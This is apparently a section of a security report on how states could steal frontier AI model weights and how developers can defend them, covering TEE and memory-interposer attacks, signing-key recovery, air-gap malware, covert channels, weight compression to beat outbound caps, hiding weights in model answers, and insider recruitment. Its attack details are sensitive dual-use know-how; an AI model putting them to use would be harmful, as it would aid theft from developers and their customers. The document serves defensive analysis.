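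Chips in a data centre also process many customers' queries together. When the *BarraCUDA* researchers fed 16 images at once to the Orin Nano, recording and preparing the data took five days instead of two. A spy could know some of the inputs by sending queries to a public model, but wouldn't know which chips handled them or what other customers had asked at the same moment.

*PAGE404* avoids most of these problems, since the spy program runs on the target chip itself. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory, and moves frequently used data closer to the GPU. Users in separate partitions share the counters and the software that moves the data, so one user's activity delays another's. Two cooperating programs could use these delays to send each other 8,100 to 15,500 bits per second. A spy watching an unsuspecting victim learns far less, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues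 recovered no weights.

Nvidia told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share the chip's fast internal link. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't need a shared link. For weight theft, Nvidia seems right so far that the leak is coarse. A frontier developer can also remove the problem by never sharing its chips with outsiders, which RAND's SL4 already requires for machines that hold weights.

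RAND's other defences mostly rely on distance and noise. At SL4, a company keeps machines with access to the weights away from windows, thin walls and other people's equipment. At SL5, it adds random noise and delays to outside connections, and makes the model's response time independent of the values of its weights. These measures should work well against a receiver across the street but are less useful against someone who can touch the hardware.

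### Opening a protected chip

Some devices that hold keys have casings and circuits designed to resist tampering. RAND lists ways around these defenses, including drilling, acid, freezing and lasers. Memory chips keep their contents briefly after losing power, and longer if they are very cold, so an attacker who freezes them may be able to read an encryption key. A brief disturbance in a chip's voltage or clock can make it skip an instruction, such as a password check.

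RAND thinks this expertise probably develops only in large organisations that carry out many physical attacks. The experts gave this kind of attack the same scores as side channels, 2 for a standard state operation (OC4) and 3 for a top-priority one (OC5). These scores apply to a device that has such protection, so they are more impressive than a 3 against an ordinary office.

Attackers can sometimes get the same secrets without touching the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the processor's built-in security controller and read a root secret from the chip's fuses, which store permanent values. AMD's confidential computing depends on that secret, and an owner can't replace it with an update.

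### What confidential computing promises

Normally a server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who controls the server can then read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor keeps the data in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't look into, and encrypts whatever it writes to memory. It also signs a statement, called an attestation, about which code it is running, and a developer can check this before sending the decryption key.

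RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this approach. RAND wanted the key to the weights to exist only inside the TEE, which would run only audited code and output only the model's answers. In 2026, experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, four places above a tamper-proof module for weights.

Confidential computing has become much more practical since 2024. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's system protects weights in the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between chips. With the right software and settings, it runs almost as fast as unprotected computing, so speed is no longer a good reason to leave it off.

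But RAND also warned that the GPU TEEs of 2024 had no protection against physical attacks, and said that a TEE for weights should have it. In 2025, researchers showed how much this protection matters.

### Reading encrypted memory for under $1,000

Three attacks that year used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The Hacker News (2025) describes two of them: Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000.

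Both worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. In October 2025 some of the WireTap researchers announced TEE.fail, which works on the current type, DDR5, and affects recent Intel and AMD server processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *TEE.fail*) built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

These processors encrypt memory deterministically, so if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An attacker who watches the memory can't decrypt it directly, but can recognise repeats and build a dictionary of which encrypted value stands for what. Battering RAM exploits the same weakness more actively, by making two addresses refer to one place in memory.

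A dictionary like this is enough to steal a signing key. To sign a message with fingerprint h, the processor uses its permanent secret key d and a fresh secret number k. It publishes two numbers, r and s, where

s = (h + r × d) / k.

The calculation uses k a few bits at a time, and each time looks up an entry in a table in memory. The attacker recognises the encrypted entries, pieces together k, and then solves for the key:

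d = (s × k − h) / r.

(The division is a special kind for whole numbers, but the algebra is the same.) Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature to get an Intel attestation key. WireTap took up to 45 minutes to get such a key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. For a 256-bit key, 45 minutes works out to about a tenth of a bit per second. Extracting two terabytes of weights at that speed would take millions of years, but the attacker needs only the key.

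With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. The developer's system would then send that computer the key that decrypts the weights. If the attacker runs the data centre, the encrypted weights may already be on the machine, so the attacker doesn't have to extract them through a side channel.

Nvidia's GPUs are affected indirectly. Their memory is sealed in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot for an interposer. But a GPU in confidential mode relies on a protected environment on the main processor. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation and reused a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer, which let them run GPU work without protection and still pass the checks.

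The encrypted values can reveal weights as well as keys. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted a model's weights from these values.

An important limit on these attacks is that the attacker needs access to the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A spy abroad would need an insider's help, a break-in or a tampered delivery. A dishonest data centre operator, or a government that can give the operator orders, can easily meet both conditions.

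### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fixes.

That position is consistent, since both companies designed their products on the assumption that the operator would keep the machines physically secure, but it is easy to overlook. Chuang and colleagues found services that used TEEs so that customers wouldn't have to trust the operator. An AI company that did the same with its weights would be relying on a protection that the processor makers never promised.

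The 2025 attacks got past several of the existing partial defences. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from other software on the machine, but it doesn't stop an attacker from reading the signals on the memory connection. Battering RAM evaded a check for duplicate addresses that runs when the machine starts. WireTap had suggested faster memory connections as one of several defences, SecurityWeek reports, but TEE.fail then worked on the faster DDR5.

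A full fix needs new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. An older Intel design for PCs resisted this type of attack because it encrypted the data differently on every write. But it protected far less memory, and Intel dropped it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026".

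Users have started to check where a processor is as well as what it signs. Some services now accept only machines that a known cloud company confirms are in its buildings, or only individual processors on an approved list. This would stop a thief from using a key taken from a server in a garage.

Relying on confidential computing also means trusting whoever runs the building. A developer with its own guarded data centre can accept that, and it still gets protection from many intruders who have only software access. A developer that rents chips abroad has to trust the operator, its technicians and any government that can order them to open a server.

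## Isolated networks and moving terabytes out unseen

A thief who can read the weights still has to get them out of the building. A company can make this harder with an air gap, which means disconnecting the machines that hold the weights from every outside network. If the machines have to stay connected, the company can limit how much data leaves them. States have crossed air gaps many times, but in the known cases they were trying to commit sabotage or steal documents, which are far smaller than a frontier model's weights.

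### How an isolated network gets connected

An air gap stops an attacker abroad from logging in to a machine, emailing it a malicious file or receiving data from it. But staff still have to bring in software updates and take out results, often on USB drives. According to RAND, an attacker can infect an internet-connected computer and wait for someone to carry an infected drive to the isolated network. The malicious program then has to run, which takes either a software flaw or a user who opens the wrong file.

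Attackers can also get staff to connect an isolated network to outside equipment. RAND describes operations that disrupt an important service in the hope that engineers will hurriedly plug in outside equipment to find the fault. This is why its SL5 rules forbid connecting such equipment.

Isolated networks also get connected to the internet by accident. Many classified government networks run software that keeps trying to reach the internet from inside, to find gaps in the isolation. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended outside connections a year, though RAND doesn't say whether that was for each network or for all the networks the expert knew. In either case, malware already inside can wait for a connection. A brief one would be enough to send out a key, but two terabytes would take almost four and a half hours even at a gigabit per second. RAND recommends that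 companies run the same kind of test at SL4 and above.

### Stuxnet and the USB drive

The most famous malware to cross an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010. According to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, operatives got a USB device carrying the worm into a Windows computer, where it exploited a software flaw. It eventually destroyed many centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Observers believe that American and Israeli teams led the operation. RAND cites press reports that a Dutch mole helped and that the worm got in through hacked suppliers.

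Stuxnet is strong evidence that a state can get a program into a guarded, isolated site. It is much weaker evidence that a state can steal data from one, because sabotage doesn't require bringing anything back out.

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malware frameworks then known for attacking air-gapped networks, which spanned 15 years. All 17 were for spying, attacked Windows computers, and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on a Windows feature that automatically starts programs from a drive.

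In most cases, the attackers ran the operation remotely. Malware on an internet-connected computer infected USB drives as people plugged them in, and the drives later brought back stolen files from the isolated network. About half of the frameworks could only carry data out, while the rest could also deliver new commands. In a few cases, evidence suggested that someone on site had helped.

Investigators have found more since then. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and on a government organisation in an EU country from 2022 to 2024. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a group backed by North Korea (Park, 2026, *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*). Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to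 Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports that this campaign again used removable media to pass commands and data between isolated machines.

So many groups have reached air-gapped networks that it clearly doesn't take a top-priority operation. RAND's experts gave a standard state operation only a 2 for this, which looks low for a network where staff use USB drives every day. But we can learn little from the known victims about networks that ban USB drives. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, recommends restricting removable media, stopping programs on a drive from starting automatically, and using software that blocks sensitive files from being copied to a drive. These ordinary measures would have helped a great deal against most of the 17 frameworks.

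An AI company would also be an unusual target because its AI servers mostly run Linux, so attackers would need different tools from the ones ESET studied. No Linux cases are known, though that may partly reflect where security companies look. A USB drive can hold terabytes, but a user would probably notice if a drive meant for a few documents was suddenly full. At SL5, RAND wants staff to use only media that hold at most a hundredth of the weights, such as optical discs, so a thief would need at least 100 of them. Several people would also have to approve each transfer, so the thief would do better to look for someone who can carry a larger device out by hand.

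### Sound, light and radio

Malware on an isolated computer can also send data without a drive or a cable by making the hardware give off a signal that a nearby device picks up. This is called a covert channel. Unlike the leaks in the previous section, it requires the attacker's software to be running on the machine to produce the signal.

*RAMBO* (Guri, 2024), a paper from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, showed that a program can make an ordinary PC transmit data by radio. Reading and writing memory produces weak radio waves, so the program can send ones and zeros by alternating between heavy memory use and rest. A receiver three metres away picked up 1,000 bits per second, with 2 to 4% of the bits wrong. At a tenth of that speed, the signal reached seven metres without errors.

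Guri's group has built many other channels. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of the subject, includes some that use fan and hard drive noise, router lights, and heat. *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch as the receiver. The table compares *RAMBO* with three of the group's earlier channels at their best reported speeds.

| Channel | Signal | Speed | Range | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send 2 terabytes |
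|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | Radio from memory | 1,000 bits per second | 3 m | 0.3 seconds | 507 years |
| AirHopper | FM radio from the screen cable | 480 bits per second | 7 m | 0.5 seconds | 1,100 years |
| Fansmitter | Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | 8 m | 17 minutes | 2 million years |
| BitWhisper | Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | 32 hours | 228 million years |

None of these could carry the weights of a frontier model. Guri concludes only that *RAMBO* can leak "relatively brief information", such as keystrokes, small files and encryption keys.

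There is also no good evidence that anyone has used such a channel in a real attack. ESET found no actual or suspected use in any of the 17 frameworks. It mentions alleged sightings elsewhere, but no peer-reviewed case. RAND lists badBIOS, malware a researcher reported in 2013, as an example of communication across an air gap, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it worked as described.

Investigators have found 17 frameworks that used USB drives to attack isolated networks and none that used sound, light or radio, most likely because spies rarely need such covert channels while USB drives work. Some covert channels may have gone undetected, since they would be even harder to discover than a USB attack. Security companies learn of new malware largely from products that report back over the internet, which a product on an isolated machine can't do. ESET calls this a significant blind spot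 and notes that several of the frameworks were active for years before anyone exposed them. But the blind spot covers USB attacks too, and investigators eventually found those.

That could change at a site that bans USB drives, but such a site would probably also ban phones and watches, the attacker's most convenient receivers. RAND's SL4 bans them near machines that hold weights, and also removes the machines' speakers, cameras and Wi-Fi parts. ESET's advice to deal with the known USB methods before the theoretical ones seems right, especially since the remedies for covert channels are mostly the same walls, distance and device bans that protect against other leaks.

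### A limit on outgoing data

A model that serves customers can't sit behind an air gap. If attackers get into the server that runs it, the size of the weights becomes one of the main obstacles to stealing them, and a cap on outgoing data slows the theft further. At 10 gigabytes a day, two terabytes of weights take 200 days to copy out. If the company has a 1% chance of noticing on any given day, the attackers have about a 13% chance of staying hidden throughout.

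Some of RAND's experts valued this cap highly, while others thought it useless and disruptive. RAND doesn't report their reasons, but some arithmetic suggests what they may have been.

At SL4, RAND proposes limiting the data that leaves a protected set-up each year to about 5% of the size of the weights, and enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with a slow cable. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or 274 megabytes a day. A typical user who gets ten pages of text a day receives about 30 kilobytes, so the set-up could serve about 9,100 people. A service with 100 million daily users sends out about three terabytes of text a day, which is more than the size of the whole model.

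RAND allows a company to have many protected set-ups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. The company could serve everyone with about 11,000 of them, or fewer if it compressed the text. But a thief who broke into many set-ups could take a different piece of the model from each, so the thief's total limit would be the sum of their caps.

A cap on outgoing data is much more practical on machines that only researchers use, because they mostly need results and charts. For these machines, RAND suggests a yearly limit of about 1% of the size of the weights at SL3, or 20 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. Even this limit is hard to put into practice. RAND's own example gives each researcher one gigabyte a month and allows up to 50 accounts, which could total 600 gigabytes a year, 30 times the suggested limit.

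Anthropic already caps its outgoing data, so a leading developer can evidently operate with some limit. But the company hasn't published how tight the caps are, and a loose cap would be easy to work with but prevent little theft. The experts who thought caps were useful were probably right about research and training machines, though the objections are stronger for servers that answer millions of customers.

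### How small the stolen file can get

A cap delays a thief less if the thief can shrink the file first. Companies already compress models to make them run faster, but they need the compressed model to work immediately, while a thief can accept one that needs repairs. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference this makes.

Their method sorts small groups of weights into clusters and replaces each group with a reference to a typical example, much as a printer can approximate a photograph with a limited set of colours. It then does the same to the remaining errors. This damages the model, so the researchers repaired it with further training. The smaller of their two main test models has 1.5 billion weights, and repairing it took a billion tokens of text, about 0.014% of what its developer had used to train it. The same share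 of GPT-4's estimated training cost would be about $11,000.

MMLU, the test in the table, consists of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. Random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
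| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The 1.15-bit result is about 14-fold compression, and the model did get worse, although Brown and colleagues describe it as 16-fold compression without loss of performance. The model's score fell by 1.6 points, but the probability it typically gave to the correct next piece of text fell by about a third. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, perhaps because the researchers repaired it with only a twentieth as much text. A copy that damaged may be no better than a model anyone can download.

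The evidence for compression of 100-fold or more is weaker still. The researchers compressed the weights of Llama-3-70B, a larger model, 160-fold, to 0.1 bits each, and the weights changed very little. But they didn't have the computing power to fully test how well the compressed model worked, so the result only suggests that larger models compress better. If they do, frontier models are more exposed than these small ones.

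Even 16-fold compression would matter a great deal. It reduces two terabytes to 125 gigabytes, which take 12.5 days to leave at 10 gigabytes a day. With the same 1% daily chance of discovery, the thief's chance of staying hidden rises from 13% to 88%. RAND's proposed caps also look much weaker:

| Limit on outgoing data | 2 terabytes, uncompressed | After 16-fold compression | After 100-fold compression |
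|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |
| SL3: 1% of the weights a year | 100 years | 6 years | 1 year |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month | 40 months | 10 or 11 weeks | 12 days |

The SL5 limit is the loosest of RAND's three for a model of this size, because it is a fixed amount. It becomes tighter than the SL4 limit only for models above 12 terabytes. In practice, a company at SL5 would have to meet the SL4 limit as well.

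RAND partly anticipated the problem by advising companies to base their caps on a tenth of the file's size or less. A company that followed this advice would limit the two-terabyte model to 10 gigabytes a year at SL4, and the 16-fold compressed version would take 12.5 years to extract. Compression therefore doesn't make caps useless, but it is a good reason to set them much lower, which is hard for a service with many customers.

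### Data hidden in ordinary answers

If the company inspects its outgoing traffic, an intruder can't simply upload the file. Brown and colleagues assume that the intruder controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to accounts under the intruder's control. They estimate the time this takes as

days = compressed size / (data per account per day × accounts × hidden share).

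These estimates are for a 3.6-terabyte model, with up to 200,000 accounts and up to a tenth of each answer available for hidden data. At these upper limits, leaking the weights through a text-only service would take 16 years, or about six months after 32-fold compression. If each account also received one image a day, it would take 118 days, or less than four days with compression. With half an hour of speech a day, it would take six days, or less than five hours with compression.

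These figures favour the thief. The small test model had already lost eight points at 28-fold compression, and a company would have a good chance of noticing 200,000 coordinated accounts. The calculation also assumes that the defenders have a 0.1% chance of discovering the intruder each day, however much the intruder does. Even so, it shows that a company would benefit most from keeping the language model on machines that send out only text and producing images and speech elsewhere. The servers holding the language model's weights would then never need a fast connection to the outside.

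Brown and colleagues also mention work by Rinberg and others on inference verification, which means checking that an answer is one the model would have given. A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, but if the company fixes the random numbers in advance, a second machine can repeat the calculation and compare the results. A server that hides data in an answer has to choose some words differently, which the comparison can reveal.

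Repeating one answer in every hundred on a second machine would add roughly 1% to the computing bill. If a thief altered 500 answers, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. However, different chips round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a word in an honest answer. The checker has to tolerate such differences, and a careful thief could hide a little data among them. But hiding only a tenth as much data in the same amount of output would make the theft take ten times as long, which would cancel most of the gain from 16-fold compression. The second machine also needs its own copy of the weights, so the company has one more place to guard.

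### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the model. One was extra training that made the weights harder to compress. It enlarged the compressed file by only 3 to 10%, so a theft that would have taken 12.5 days would take at most about 14 days.

Another defence is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. In parts of a language model, only the product of two tables of numbers affects the output. If the company multiplies one table by 2 and divides the other by 2, the product stays the same, and more complicated changes work in the same way. But the product never changes, so a thief can use it to line the pieces up again. The researchers did this easily for a single layer, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

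They preferred a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records where and when the company made that copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary fine-tuning without errors. They didn't test it against a thief who tried to remove it, and heavy compression might destroy it anyway. A watermark can't stop a theft, and it helps only if someone can later examine the stolen weights, which a state using them in secret wouldn't allow.

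*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) protects weights from a different kind of thief, who copies a chip's memory from outside the server's software. The thief could be another customer of the same data centre, or someone who attaches a device to the connection between the processor and the GPU. AI software normally stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory reveals how they fit together. CloakLM shuffles the weights and scatters them across the memory, while the software that runs the model keeps a map of where they are. It also restricts traffic between the processor and the GPU, which leaves less spare capacity for copying.

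Jain and colleagues report that models run at close to normal speed with CloakLM. They put the delay from confidential computing at 10 to 20%, though tests on Nvidia's newer chips have found a much smaller delay. CloakLM can be used alongside confidential computing, which controls access to a GPU's main memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted.

Scrambled weights are still the real numbers, and a state with enough time might work out the order. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. They also don't consider attackers who control the server's operating system or can read the map. The intruder Brown and colleagues describe already has the unencrypted weights on the server, so CloakLM would do little to stop that theft.

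## Insiders and physical entry

An attacker might do better to use someone who already works at a company than to hide on its servers for months. RAND lists five ways to use people against their employer and seven ways for outsiders to gain physical access to the machines. Its experts agreed that insiders are a leading risk but disagreed widely about how feasible these methods are.

### How a state gets someone inside

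The simplest method is to pay an employee. RAND groups this with cooperation for other reasons, such as loyalty or a grudge. A state can also extort an employee by threatening them or a relative, or get its own agent hired. It can also target the company as a whole, either by putting pressure on it through an investor or business partner, or by obtaining access that the company itself approves, for instance for a joint project.

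| Method | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access control | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 |

Approved access and pressure through investors or partners also score two points higher for OC5 than for OC4, while extortion scores at most one point higher.

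Bribery scores 4 even for crime syndicates, because it takes little more than money and a way to approach an insider. The bribes can be small. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*, the sailor, Jinchao Wei, sold defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000. An OC4 operation could pay that amount more than 800 times. A senior AI researcher would presumably want far more, but companies also depend on technicians and contractors who earn ordinary wages.

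Approaching an insider is riskier for the spy than paying one. According to RAND, recruiters often look for people with access and some weakness, then make contact through a professional relationship under a false identity. If 5% of those approached would agree and 30% would report it, the spy has only a 14% chance (5 in 35) of finding a helper before someone reports the approach. If only 5% would report it, the chance is 50%. This is a good argument for the reporting programme that RAND recommends at SL3, although a patient recruiter may never say anything that seems worth reporting.

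Placing a candidate takes longer because the agent needs real skills, a convincing history and time to earn trust. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the people behind Stuxnet set up several front companies to get one mechanic into Iran's Natanz plant. Few crime syndicates would go to such trouble, and they score only 1.

### Agreement on the risk, disagreement on the route

Experts can agree about the total risk but disagree about individual methods. In an invented example, one expert gives a state a 50% chance of succeeding with bribery and 10% each with placement and extortion, while another gives it 10% with bribery, 50% with placement and 10% with extortion. If the methods are independent, both experts put the chance that at least one works at about 60%.

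Insiders can also do damage without a foreign recruiter. An angry employee may steal files alone, and a careless one may let an attacker in. RAND describes a 2008 case in which a USB device found in a car park at a base in the Middle East infected the US Department of Defense with malware. Because of cases like this, an expert who doubts that spies can easily bribe AI researchers could still rank insiders as the top threat.

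The answer also depends on what the insider is supposed to take. Participants in the later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. But they were discussing the theft of ideas, which an insider can reveal by accident in conversation, unlike terabytes of weights.

### What insiders have taken

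The best-documented case at an AI developer involved Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer, but not model weights. Meanwhile, Ding discussed a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founded another.

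Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went on for almost a year. According to the indictment, Ding changed the format of the files before uploading them, which helped to avoid immediate detection, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. The case is much better evidence that ideas are easy to steal than that weights are, because 2,000 pages of plain text take up only about 6 megabytes, and two terabytes of weights are more than 300,000 times larger.

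There is no good evidence that China directed Ding. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria had ruled earlier that the law didn't require a government to have sponsored the theft, so prosecutors failed to prove something easier than state direction.

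A state that rewards people for bringing research to the country can benefit from thefts it did not order. Ding had applied to one such Chinese programme, a government "talent plan" in Shanghai. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's view that the application suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

Ding received one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret theft (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Wei, who dealt with an actual intelligence officer, received more than 16 years.

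US prosecutors said that Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, to collect information on its critics. Alzabarah looked up the private data of more than 6,000 users in 2015, though his job maintaining the site didn't require such access, and then left for Saudi Arabia. In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo, whose rewards included a luxury watch, of acting as a Saudi agent. Neither man needed advanced hacking, and stricter limits on what each employee could see would have prevented much of the damage.

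North Korea places workers on a much larger scale. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said North Koreans with stolen or false identities had obtained remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Helpers in the United States kept the company laptops at home so the workers seemed to be in the country. The regime mainly wanted the workers' wages, but some workers also stole data. Prosecutors said one took export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

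This shows that a state can get many people past ordinary hiring checks, at least for remote jobs, but not that those people could reach a frontier model's weights. A company would stop most of this scheme by giving new remote staff no access to the weights and meeting people in person before trusting them with more. These measures would do little against an agent who applies under their real name with a real degree.

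Vetting can also fail with senior people. Peter Williams, an executive at the US defence company L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). He ran a unit that made hacking tools for governments, and he sold some of the tools to a Russian broker. The United States sanctioned the broker, which trades as Operation Zero, in February 2026, according to *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. The broker advertised that it had Russian government customers, but that doesn't prove that Russia ordered the theft.

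### Former spies on the payroll

AI companies have started to hire people who know how intelligence services recruit. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 24 November 2026 that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit the building where it develops its most advanced AI.

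In its filing before it went public, Anthropic also told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they are hired.

Separate rooms and buildings probably protect ideas more than weights, which are on servers elsewhere. The new staff could help more with protecting both, because they know what a slow recruitment looks like from the recruiter's side. But their former employers have had serious failures too. Ana Montes passed a polygraph while spying for Cuba inside US intelligence.

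### How many people should have access

RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. The table shows why the number could matter. It assumes that each person has an independent 1% chance of helping a thief, a figure invented for illustration.

| People with access | Chance of at least one helper | Chance of at least two |
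|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last column matters if the company requires two people to approve access. That rule works very well in a group of 20 but could fail in a group of 1,000, where a thief with one helper may find a second helper to approve the request. The company can make this harder by choosing the second approver at random.

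The 1% might not stay fixed after the cut. If a state directed all its effort at 20 people instead of 100 and made each five times as likely to help, the chance of at least one helper would be 64%, about the same as before. However, a company can watch and protect 20 people much better than 100. At SL5, RAND wants companies to protect executives and people who handle sensitive material.

Staffing is also a problem. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes at least nine people working 40 hours a week, before holidays and illness. A company with three data centres would need 27 people for this task alone, and its researchers would still have to wait for access.

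RAND thinks the narrow interfaces it recommends from SL3 upwards can ease much of this conflict. A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model could submit the data and settings, let a program on the protected machine do the training, and get back the test results. A thousand people could work this way while only 20 had access to the file itself. An expert who wants to limit access to the low tens of people and one who thinks that limit would cripple research could both accept this arrangement.

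Access through an interface suits some work better than others. Researchers who study how a model works internally may need detailed measurements from millions of its parts, and an interface that supplied them all could leak a lot of information. Someone also has to maintain the interface and look after the keys.

RAND is particularly concerned about emergency access, which administrators or legal staff may have so they can reach data quickly in a crisis or comply with the law. This access bypasses many other defences, and some departments that have it know little about technology. A company that counts only its researchers could report that 20 people have access when many more do.

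### Screening without a nationality test

The fewer people a company trusts with its weights, the more carefully it will want to vet them. Nationality can affect the risk, because China can threaten a researcher's parents more easily if they live in China, and Chinese law requires citizens to support intelligence work. But nationality is a poor test of whether someone is a spy. If a company employed 500 Chinese nationals and two were agents, excluding them all would punish 498 innocent people.

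The rule would also miss many of the insiders described above. Montes and Abouammo were US citizens, and Williams is Australian. In addition, US law generally forbids employers from choosing staff by national origin, although export rules and government contracts can restrict who may see certain technology.

Suspicion can also affect the courts. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have charged Ding with economic espionage if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. A jury later found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but prosecutors could have been right about the theft and still treated China differently. The case against Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, was a clearer failure. A judge acquitted him on every charge, according to LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). His case came from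 the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese espionage. The department ended the campaign in 2022 after complaints that it cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent.

Driving researchers away can help the rival too. In the 1950s the United States suspected the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies and eventually sent him to China, where he led that country's missile programme.

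Checking everyone for the same specific warning signs is fairer and probably more effective than judging people by nationality. Ding's secret role at a Chinese company was a much better reason for concern than his passport. The company could also offer confidential help to staff whose relatives receive threats, since employees who expect to lose their jobs for reporting a threat have a strong reason to hide it. At SL4, RAND also recommends that companies occasionally test employees' integrity and vet investors and others with influence as well as staff.

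### Getting in unnoticed

A spy without a helper inside has to get past locks, cameras and guards. Modern locks and cameras are computers, so a state can attack them with the same skills it uses on servers. RAND describes researchers who made master keys for hotels by exploiting a flaw in a digital lock system, and activists who got into a huge number of Verkada security cameras. The activists could have used the footage to look for blind spots before a break-in.

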